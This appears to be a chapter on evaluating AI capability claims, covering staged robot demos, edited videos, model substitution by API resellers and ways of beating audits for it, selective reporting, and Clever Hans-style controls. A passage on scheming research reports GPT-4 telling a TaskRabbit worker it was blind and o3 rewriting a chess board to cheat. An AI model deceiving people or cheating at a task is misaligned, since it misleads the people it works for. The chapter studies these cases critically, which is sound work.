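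### What witnesses remember

Many people judge a demonstration afterwards, from memory or from someone else's account, and performers prepare for this. Fuller advised fake psychics to declare loudly that they had never touched the key, because people would remember the statement and forget that the performer had been holding it. Rensink and Kuhn describe an experiment in which participants watched a video of a magician bending a key and putting it down on a table. Half were also given a suggestion that the key was still bending, and those participants were more likely to report seeing it bend on the table.

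The earliest experiment of this kind, in the 1880s, concerned slate-writing, in which messages supposedly written by spirits appeared on a blank slate. According to a catalogue from the Society for Psychical Research, Charles Massey had published a defence of such phenomena in the society's *Proceedings*. In 1887 Richard Hodgson and S. J. Davey replied in the same volume with a practical test. Davey held several fake séances for sitters who did not know he was using tricks, and asked each to write an account afterwards. He published the accounts with notes on their errors. Sitters left out many events, put others in the wrong order and described some that had never happened.

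Hodgson later wrote that anyone who does not know how a trick works will give "a misdescription of its fundamental conditions". A witness may leave out only a very small detail. Hereward Carrington, who studied fake mediums, complained in 1907 that witnesses usually reported the slates "were then placed on the table" without saying who put them there. Phillips's report on the bent keys had a similar gap.

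Davey knew how he had done each trick, so he could recognise errors that an ordinary investigator would miss. But he both performed the tricks and judged the accounts, and Wiseman criticises his study for making no real attempt to isolate what made testimony more or less reliable. In 1932 Theodore Besterman reported a partial replication, with 42 sitters at six fake séances. Many failed to report major disturbances, such as the experimenter leaving the room and coming back, and some reported that stationary objects had moved. Experienced sitters did little better than beginners.

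In *Recalling pseudo-psychic demonstrations*, Wiseman and Morris asked whether belief makes a difference. In their first experiment, 37 students in Aberdeen watched a six-minute film of a man who, they were told, claimed psychic powers. He identified hidden cards and made a fork bend and break. The students answered questions about details that mattered to the method, such as whether he had touched the cutlery beforehand, and about details that did not. The experimenter then told them the man was a magician and asked a second set of questions. In a second experiment, 33 people spent about five minutes writing down possible explanations before answering any questions.

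These are the average scores for the details that mattered, out of 8:

| Tricks | Before the reveal: believers | Before: disbelievers | After the reveal: believers | After: disbelievers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, metal bending | 3.9 | 5.3* | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Experiment 1, card reading | 5.1 | 5.9* | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Experiment 2, metal bending | 5.3 | 6.5* | 5.7 | 6.8* |
| Experiment 2, card reading | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.7* |

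*Disbelievers scored significantly higher (one-sided test, 5% level).

Disbelievers did significantly better in five of the eight comparisons. They might have just guessed that anything suspicious had happened, so the second experiment included questions to which the suspicious answer was wrong. Disbelievers did not do significantly worse on these, which suggests that they did remember more.

The effect is modest and probably fragile. In the first experiment, the gap disappeared after the reveal, as if believers had stored the details but could not retrieve them while they thought the man was psychic. Wiseman's thesis describes what appears to be the same session in Aberdeen, with 35 students and different scoring and grouping, but there the gap appears only after the reveal.

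The scores are also low for both groups. Someone who ticked "cannot recall" every time would have scored 4, slightly more than the believers did on the first metal-bending trick. The thesis also reports how well 29 people could explain the key and fork tricks. The film contained everything they needed, but disbelievers averaged only 1.28 points out of a possible 6.5, and believers 0.67. Scepticism helped people a little in remembering the tricks, but it did not enable them to work out how the tricks were done.

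The film showed only tricks, so anyone who assumed a trick would be right. Wiseman and Morris proposed a further study, using footage that sleight of hand could not explain, to test whether disbelievers would be puzzled or would wrongly dismiss the man as a fake.

### Questions for a viewer of an AI demonstration

The same five steps apply to a filmed or live demonstration of an AI system. The viewer must avoid both dismissing a genuine success and believing a false one. A question that nobody can answer leaves part of the claim unknown, but it is not evidence of a trick.

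| Step | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Framing | Has the viewer already decided that this is real, or that it is hype? |
| Counter-explanations | How else could the presenter have produced this result, including by work done before the showing began? |
| Plausibility | Is the viewer rejecting an explanation because it seems too simple or too much trouble, and what would success be worth to the presenter? |
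| Controls | Which of these explanations did someone block or check for, and which remain open? |
| Outcome | Is there a full record of what happened, and what result would have counted as a failure? |

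## How can an AI demonstration be staged?

In October 1977 a Pittsburgh department store advertised a visit from a household robot called Sam Strugglegear. Its maker, Quasar Industries of New Jersey, said it could vacuum, serve drinks, babysit and recognise 4,800 spoken words. Carnegie Mellon University, also in Pittsburgh, was known for its speech recognition research, and friends of the staff rang to ask how this robot could be so much better at it than they were. Four of the staff went to the store to find out.

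### The man in the blue suit

Fox and Reid (1977), in *The Carnegie-Mellon University Artificial Intelligence Lab meets 'The Ultimate Home Appliance'*, describe a five-foot aerosol can on wheels that chatted with customers on any subject. Visitors first tested its senses. Its motors kept spinning when they blocked its way, and covering its faceplate had no effect. Yet it moved around the shop without hitting anything. If it could not see, somebody was probably steering it, so the visitors began to watch the crowd instead of the robot.

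A man in a blue suit stood about ten feet away with his hand to his mouth and a wire dangling from his waist to his shoe. Whenever the robot talked, he muttered into his hand. Someone in the group asked him whether many people figured out what he was doing. He said no, they were usually too busy watching the robot to notice him.

That explained how the robot spoke but not how it was steered. A second group, of eight people, went to the robot's evening show in a suburban store and found a man at the back with one hand inside an airline bag. He said he was a truck driver, and he called for store officials when the group tried to match his hand movements to the robot's. They never saw inside the bag, but they heard the man with the microphone tell an official, "Tell him we want to take it for a walk." The official then went over and whispered to the man with the bag.

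Quasar told Kleinfield (1977), a New York Times reporter, that it sometimes used remote control but did not have to. Its marketing director called the store appearances "a magic show" and said they had nothing to do with the household robot it planned to sell for $4,000. That would have been a fair defence if Quasar had told the shoppers the same thing. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, had also heard from a General Motors researcher who saw the act in Detroit. In his *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics*, McCarthy (1978) concluded that Quasar passed off the speech recognition as genuine when it could, and admitted using remote control when knowledgeable people pressed it.

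A shopper could have exposed a hidden operator in the store by showing the robot a written word that nobody else there could see. This test no longer works, because an operator in another building can see through the robot's cameras. Testers now have to cut the robot's connection, for example by running it in a room that blocks radio signals. Some robots that have no hidden operator would also stop working there, because their models run on distant computers. For those, testers need control of the remote computer or a complete record of what it exchanged with the robot.

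### Remote operation in 2025 and 2026

At a Tesla event in 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Tesla did not advertise that people were controlling some of the robots remotely, though one robot's voice told a guest that a human was assisting it. According to Popular Science, Tesla has admitted operating Optimus remotely at past events.

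This history influenced how people interpreted an incident in Miami in December 2025. An Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. To many viewers, it looked like an operator pulling off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not respond to questions, and the cause is unknown. A hidden operator is the obvious explanation, but a robot acting alone might conceivably have learned the gesture from training, since Tesla has trained its robots with workers who wore such headsets.

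In May 2026, viewers accused Figure, a Californian company, of remotely operating the humanoids it livestreamed sorting packages. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied this, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026). He said the robot made the hand movement that viewers found suspicious every time it turned left to grab packages. Anyone with the recording can check whether the movement recurs on every left turn, which would be unlikely if a person were controlling the robot. The robots handled nearly 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or about one every three seconds.

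Figure AI's livestream of humanoid robots sorting packages was better evidence than a short film because it showed the robots' mistakes. The roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. But the stream's length does little to rule out remote human operators, who can work in shifts. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the software ran entirely on board the robots. If so, they should be able to sort packages in a radio-shielded room, and an hour of that would be stronger evidence of autonomy than another 50 hours on camera.

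Other makers disclose that a person is controlling the robot. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X, which an employee in a headset controlled throughout. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. 1X's launch film used on-screen text to mark the scenes in which NEO acted autonomously. A reviewer counted two, in which it answered the door and put away dishes.

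Labels that say whether a robot is autonomous are far from standard. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label, and five had none. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X. The sample is small, and a missing label does not imply a hidden operator.

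A label also tells viewers only how much human help a system had, not how often it fails. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* states that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with "no resets and no human intervention", but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no data on error rates.

The main argument for remote operation is that robots learn from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who trains humanoids and can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Companies can also sell remote operation as a service. 1X lets owners book a company "Expert" to guide NEO through chores it doesn't know, and The Robot Report has urged the company to sell NEO as a body for remote workers too, provided it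 is upfront about when a person is in control. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) reports that Honda showed an "avatar robot" of this kind at a Japanese trade fair in October 2026.

This defence is sound as long as the audience knows that a person is operating the robot. The demonstration can then be good evidence for a narrower claim, that the robot's hands and balance are good enough for the task if it has a capable enough controller.

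### When hidden labour becomes fraud

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero. Investors could have checked the claim with a record of how each order was completed, but not with a test order, because the goods would have arrived either way.

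The Quasar affair also prompted a letter to the US Justice Department. But McCarthy doubted that the law should protect people from false claims about a company's future plans, and suggested that Quasar might at most have to hold customers' deposits in escrow. The charges against Saniger, by contrast, concern claims about what the app was supposedly already doing.

### Edited footage

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what it saw. Google confirmed to the BBC that staff had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts, not moving pictures and speech (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). Gizmodo adds that some of these prompts differed from the ones in the video. The description under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.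 Google also explained the method in a blog post for developers on the day of the release, but few of the video's viewers are likely to have read it.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a Fortune conference that month that the film was "completely real", because the prompts and the responses were real. Her defence does not cover the conditions under which Gemini produced those responses. Whoever picks a still frame decides which moment matters, and a typed prompt can supply context that the spoken words leave out. Viewers credited Gemini with following a scene as it unfolded, when staff had done part of that work.

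An uncut film with a clock in view would have exposed the delays, but the typing could still have happened off camera, so the film needs a matching log of everything that went into the model. An outsider could also use that log to send the same inputs to the same model and see whether similar answers come back.

### A rehearsed route

A Tesla film from October 2016 shows a Model X driving itself from a house to the company's headquarters and parking. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, testified about the film in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters found the transcript six months later.

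InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies* reports that Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, said the company had mapped the video's route in 3D beforehand and that drivers had taken over during test runs. The car crashed into a fence while practising the parking. The video showed it stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which the system could not do at the time, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Elluswamy testified that the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), rather than to show accurately what customers could get in 2016.

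Engineers routinely rehearse prototypes, and Tesla could have honestly released the same film with a caption disclosing the map and the failed runs. Without that caption, viewers had no reason to think the car would do worse on another road. An uncut recording would not have shown them the preparation, which was finished before filming began. The remedy is for an outsider to choose the destination on the day of the demonstration, after the company has stopped changing the software.

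### Another model behind the name

Testers usually reach a commercial model through an API, a paid interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. They never see the model, so a provider can charge for one model and run another. Resellers offer cheap access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, often in countries that the official services exclude. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of the services closely.

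Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly when accessed through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller would have badly underrated Google's model. The team couldn't tell the cause from the low scores alone, so it also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to a set of chosen questions with the answers of known models.

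Researchers checked eight models at each of three resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the fingerprint of the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. In four of the 11, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

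A provider that expects an audit can hide a model substitution much better. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the common checks and how to get past them. One possible substitute is a compressed copy of the advertised model, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run.

| Check | What it misses |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction to give another name. Models also rarely know their own size or whether they are compressed |
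| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | Compressed copies, which it told from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing |
| Run a benchmark and compare the score | Compressed copies, which score almost the same, and providers who recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model |
| Compare many answers statistically with the real model's | A provider who uses a compressed copy for only a fifth of requests |
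| Compare the probabilities the model gives to each word | Little, but testers need their own copy of the model and a provider who reveals the probabilities |

Fingerprints can also be faked. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass for a stronger one. An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest provider. Cai and colleagues turned off the random element in two open models and sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

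A passed identity check covers only the requests that the auditor sent. Testers can make evasion harder by mixing unannounced checks with the real test questions, using the same account and style for both. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because they feared the services would change. Hardware that certifies which model it is running would be stronger evidence, but providers have to install it. None of these checks helps if a developer gets its headline score from a private version that customers never receive. An undisclosed safety filter can also make the right model look like a weaker one.

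### Putting the controls together

Suppose a company claims that its robot can load the dishwasher in an ordinary kitchen without help. The testers take a copy of the software before they choose the kitchens and dirty dishes, so that nobody can adjust the robot to suit them. One continuous recording starts before the robot enters and covers both the robot and the company's staff, who wait in another room without phones or controllers.

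Isolating the robot is harder, because a stranger's kitchen is difficult to shield from radio signals. The testers could run some trials in a mock kitchen inside a shielded room, after confirming that the company's remote controls do not work there. If the robot did well in real kitchens but failed in the mock one, they would have reason to examine its network traffic. The failure alone would not prove cheating, since the robot might depend on a distant computer rather than a human operator.

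The maker and the evaluator need to agree on what counts as help. When Figure tested its robot in 30 homes it had never seen, any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety ended and counted as a failure. The company reported a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for the same system without its new training method. A log should also include milder interventions, such as moving a chair or restarting a program, with the time and reason for each. Such a log also protects an honest maker, because readers can tell one restart in a long afternoon from constant steering.

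Finally, the robot has to do the task many times. A robot that fails a quarter of the time can easily be filmed succeeding, but it would get through ten attempts in a row without a failure only about 6% of the time.

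## How far can selective reporting inflate a capability claim?

A company can make a weak system look strong without staging anything if it runs the system many times and shows only a run that worked. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose Tern, the invented coding agent, fixes a certain bug 5% of the time. If its maker runs it 50 times, the chance that every run fails is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the maker has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to film. On average, 47 or 48 of the runs would fail, and the maker could leave them out of the demonstration.

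| Success rate on one run | At least one success in 10 runs | In 50 runs | In 200 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether Tern fixes this bug 5% or 50% of the time. If the maker announces a single run in advance, a success is ten times as likely at the 50% rate. If the maker can choose from 50 runs, at least one success is almost certain at the 50% rate and 92% likely at the 5% rate. A film of a success is then only 1.08 times as likely at the 50% rate, so it barely helps the viewer tell which rate is true.

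### Pass@k, majority voting and best-of-n

Researchers often give a model several attempts deliberately and say so. They have three common ways of turning the attempts into a score.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, averaged over the tasks. Testers usually estimate it by making *n* attempts at each task, where *n* is larger than *k*. If *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include a success.

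In *majority voting*, the system produces several answers and submits the most common one. In *best-of-n*, a selector picks one of *n* answers to submit. The selector might be a second model, a set of software tests or a person.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time:

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 30% | How often is a single answer right? |
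| Pass@10 | 97% | Will ten attempts include a right answer, if someone can recognise it? |
| Majority voting, many attempts | Near 100% if the wrong answers are scattered; near 0% if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer | Is the model's most common answer right? |
| Best-of-10 | Between 30% for a selector that picks at random and 97% for one that always recognises a right answer | How good are the model and its selector together? |

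Pass@k suits formal mathematics, because Lean can verify a correct proof among any number of wrong ones. It also suits a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying. It would badly mislead someone who wants a tax return filled in and can't tell which of ten versions is right. A business that runs an agent every night needs it to work every time, which pass@k does not measure.

An average success rate alone does not determine pass@k. A model that scores 5% on one attempt per task might have a 5% chance of solving each task, in which case its pass@50 is 92%. Or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@50 is still 5%.

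Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős conjectures look more like the second case. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It resolved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed, so Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts overall, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, Astra would have resolved about 13 of the 61 conjectures at least once, but it resolved only five. More attempts did help, since Astra resolved two of the five in only one of three attempts, but they helped much less than the average rate would suggest.

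### Choosing the target afterwards and stopping when ahead

A presenter can also run one test and decide afterwards what counts as success. The statistician and professional magician Persi Diaconis saw this happen at Harvard in May 1972, when a young man called B.D. showed his supposed psychic powers to an audience mostly from the psychology faculty. In *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, Diaconis (1978) describes how onlookers shuffled a red pack and a blue pack and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They turned over cards from both packs together until one of the named cards appeared. When the three of hearts appeared in the red pack, B.D. shouted "Fourteen," and the fourteenth card further down the blue pack was also the three of hearts.

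The chance of finding that card in that position is about one in fifty. But B.D. had not said beforehand what would count. The audience would also have been impressed if both threes of hearts had appeared at the same moment, if the ace in one pack had matched the three in the other, or if the right card had been fifteenth. The ace of spades would have done as well. Diaconis calculated that the chance of some such success was better than one in eight. Even the three of diamonds would have been "close", and after one near miss B.D. rubbed his eyes and complained that he was having trouble seeing the suits. (Diaconis also saw him use sleight of hand in other tests, but this effect needed none.)

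Someone who decides what counts as success after seeing the results is exploiting what Diaconis calls *multiple end points*. An AI company can do this by accident. Suppose it compares a new model with an equally good old one on 20 independent benchmarks, using a test that wrongly finds an improvement 5% of the time. The company has a 64% chance of finding at least one improvement to announce. Preregistration, or recording the success criterion before seeing results, prevents this.

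B.D. could also have stopped early. Diaconis notes that if the two threes had turned up together, the experiment might have ended there as a triumph. Someone who guesses 100 coin tosses at random has a 92% chance of having more right than wrong at some point, and could stop there. A developer who compares two equally good models question by question, and stops while the new one is winning, has the same advantage. Fixing the number of questions in advance removes it.

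Feedback also raises scores, even when ability stays the same. Someone who guesses the order of a shuffled pack gets an average of one card right. If she hears after each guess whether it was correct, the best strategy raises the average to 1.72, and if she sees each card after guessing it, to about 4.5. An AI agent that learns whether its answer passed and may try again has a similar advantage over one that gets no feedback, so testers should not compare the two agents' scores directly.

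### The best of 27 versions

Selective reporting can inflate benchmark scores as well as filmed demonstrations. Suppose a company builds 27 equally good versions of a model, tests each on 500 questions and announces the highest score. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts each score, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/500) for a model that answers a share *q* of questions correctly. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high.

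On a 500-question test, the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right is 2.2 percentage points, so the announced score would be about 4.5 points too high. For a model that gets 80% right, the excess is about 3.6 points. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions tested. The best score from ten versions is 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best from a hundred is 2.5 standard errors too high. Using 2,000 questions would halve the excess in each case.

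These figures assume that the errors are independent. But all 27 versions usually answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score without giving any version an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half. The versions may also differ in actual ability. When those differences are about as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is real and the other half disappears on a fresh test.

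### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its organisers, now called Arena, convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

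In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena using records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main site. Providers could withdraw a version and keep its score private.

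Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so their audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to select, but not how much it gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and an experiment. The paper gives two simulation results that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. In the experiment, they secretly entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

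Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It added that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a provider who may choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. A gap of 17 points is ordinary noise at that number of votes. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally strong versions would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. For 27 equally strong versions, the excess would be about 13 points with 3,000 votes each and 22 with 1,000. A gain of 50 or 100 points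 would require versions that differed in strength.

Arena regards finding the best version of a model as a service to everyone. The improvement can be real, but it may be in pleasing Arena's voters. In April 2025 the organisers announced that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, which Meta "should have made clearer", according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). They then added the publicly released version. The problem was in the system slot of the claim, because readers took one model's score for another's.

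Private testing also gives providers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the gain does not carry over directly to human votes, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and another model as the judge.

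The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that anyone could take part. It also pointed out that Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. However, Singh and colleagues say Cohere's entries on the main leaderboard were part of the study.

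Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules as of 30 April, still allows providers to test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version. But if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena now labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena also lists the models it has retired, as the researchers had asked.

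Collecting new votes is a sensible remedy for noise, because luck in the first round does not carry over to the second. It works fully only if Arena discards the votes that guided the selection. If Arena pools equal numbers of old and new votes, about half of the inflation remains. Arena does not state in its rules whether it discards or pools the old votes. Readers still cannot find out how many versions a provider tried.

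### The missing failures in AI mathematics

A computer-checked proof is still valid even if the same system failed on a thousand other problems, so mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing the success rate. They do need the rate to predict whether AI will solve the next problem and how much solving it is likely to cost.

Tao (2026) warned in January that people have little incentive to report an AI's failures on open problems, and that such reports spread less widely than reports of successes. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both. The true success rate on Erdős problems, according to the database, was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant a substantial number of solutions, though Tao noted that they were mostly to easier problems.

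Company announcements rarely allow this calculation. OpenAI said that its disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, which quotes the statement, does not give the collection's size. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts. These results are extraordinary, but the success rate cannot be calculated from the total alone. It would be 74% if the company had attempted 500 problems, and under 4% if it had attempted 10,000.

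Several tests in 2026 did have a known denominator:

| Problems | Solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Erdős problems in Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January | Not a fixed test | About 1–2% |
| 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, in a study cited by Adamczewski and Bloom | 9 | 2.5% |
| 68 Erdős conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty, August (GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each) | 2 | 3% |
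| 10 research problems with unpublished solutions, First Proof's third batch, October (best system) | 9 | 90% |

The problems changed between January and August, so the first three rates understate how much AI improved. The January successes were mostly on easy problems. For the August test, Bloom picked conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them, so a 3% success rate there is a much greater achievement than the January results. The 90% rate came from problems that mathematicians had already solved with short proofs. Each rate depends on who chose the problems and how, so none of them is the success rate of AI in mathematics as a whole.

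The number of successes depends on what counts as one. In the study of 353 statements, the nine solved statements came from only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or weaker variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

### Alarming anecdotes and collections of failures

Researchers, like companies, can report selectively. An alarming example attracts attention much as a spectacular success does. Some AI safety researchers look for signs of *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this research relies too heavily on anecdotes.

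Attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes show how selective reporting can inflate a capability claim. The chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But her trainers had a huge number of signs to choose from and did not work out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

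In a widely repeated story about scheming, GPT-4 reportedly told a worker on the TaskRabbit website during a pre-release test that it was blind, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as attempts to "hack" the game, when the model might simply have played badly. This is B.D.'s trick of widening the target. In the same study, though, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence that it often cheats.

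Their paper recommends that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred, and under what circumstances, alongside the striking examples. It does not conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely. Mayne reports in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some readers thought the paper's criticisms were overdue, while others privately said it missed the point. He finds its core recommendations hard to dispute and suspects that people disagree about how far they apply.

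A single case can be enough evidence for some claims. If a company claims that its model never blackmails anyone, one clear instance refutes the claim, however many attempts it took to find. An anecdote can also show that a model is able to do something, provided the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident, but it can't show how often the model would do it in ordinary use. One study of deception made this distinction, calling its example an "existence proof" and drawing no conclusions from it about likelihood. Summerfield and colleagues still object that other people cite such examples as stronger evidence.

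Sceptics can also report selectively, and the same arithmetic applies. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs, so anyone who wants a screenshot of a failure will probably get one. Such screenshots prove that the system makes those mistakes, but without the number of attempts, they are no better evidence of a low success rate than Tern's film is of a high one.

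Diaconis describes a distinguished sceptic, the mathematician William Feller, who made this kind of mistake. In records of card packs used in psychic research, Feller found long runs of symbols that matched before and after shuffling, and he took them as proof of very bad shuffling. But each pack had only five symbols, each repeated five times, and two critics used random numbers to show that long matching runs also appear in well-shuffled packs. Feller misunderstood their demonstration and accused them of "a distinct twinge of the supernatural". His error stayed in his famous textbook through three editions, although his students and colleagues told Diaconis that the error was widely known.

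## How can a model's ability be separated from hints, scaffolding and shortcuts?

When a person and a system produce an answer together, a tester can find out which one supplied it by giving them different information. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst did this in 1907 with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums. A commission of 13 experts had already found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. The commission was right, but it had not worked out where the answers came from.

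### Whose answer is it?

In one of Pfungst's tests, Hans's trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so neither knew the sum. The men repeated each test immediately, this time knowing the answer. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when the men did not know the answer and 29 of 31 when they did, according to Pfungst's results as quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020).

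Moments after each test, Hans faced the same task again, this time with people who knew the answer, and he nearly always succeeded. Tiredness or a bad mood therefore couldn't explain his failures. The difference was what the people knew, so the answers must have come from them.

Psychologists used a sharper version of this design in the 1990s to test *facilitated communication*, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often someone with autism, while the person types. It produced fluent messages from people who had never shown that they could read, and many parents and teachers believed that these people were writing the messages themselves. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues tested twelve people with autism and nine helpers in New York State. They showed the disabled person and the helper one picture each, so that neither could see the other's,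 and the pair then typed what the picture showed. The two pictures were the same in some trials and different in others, and in a third set of trials the helper saw no picture.

When the helper had seen a different picture or none, no typed answer correctly named the picture shown to the disabled person. Several answers named the picture that only the helper had seen. The helpers did not realise that they were steering the typing, so asking them would not have revealed where the answers came from. The result shows that the typed answers were not the disabled people's own, but it does not show that they had nothing to say.

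Showing the subject and the helper different pictures gives better evidence than withholding the answer from the helper. A failure when the helper doesn't know the answer shows that the performance depends on the helper in some way, but an answer that names the helper's picture shows what the helper contributed.

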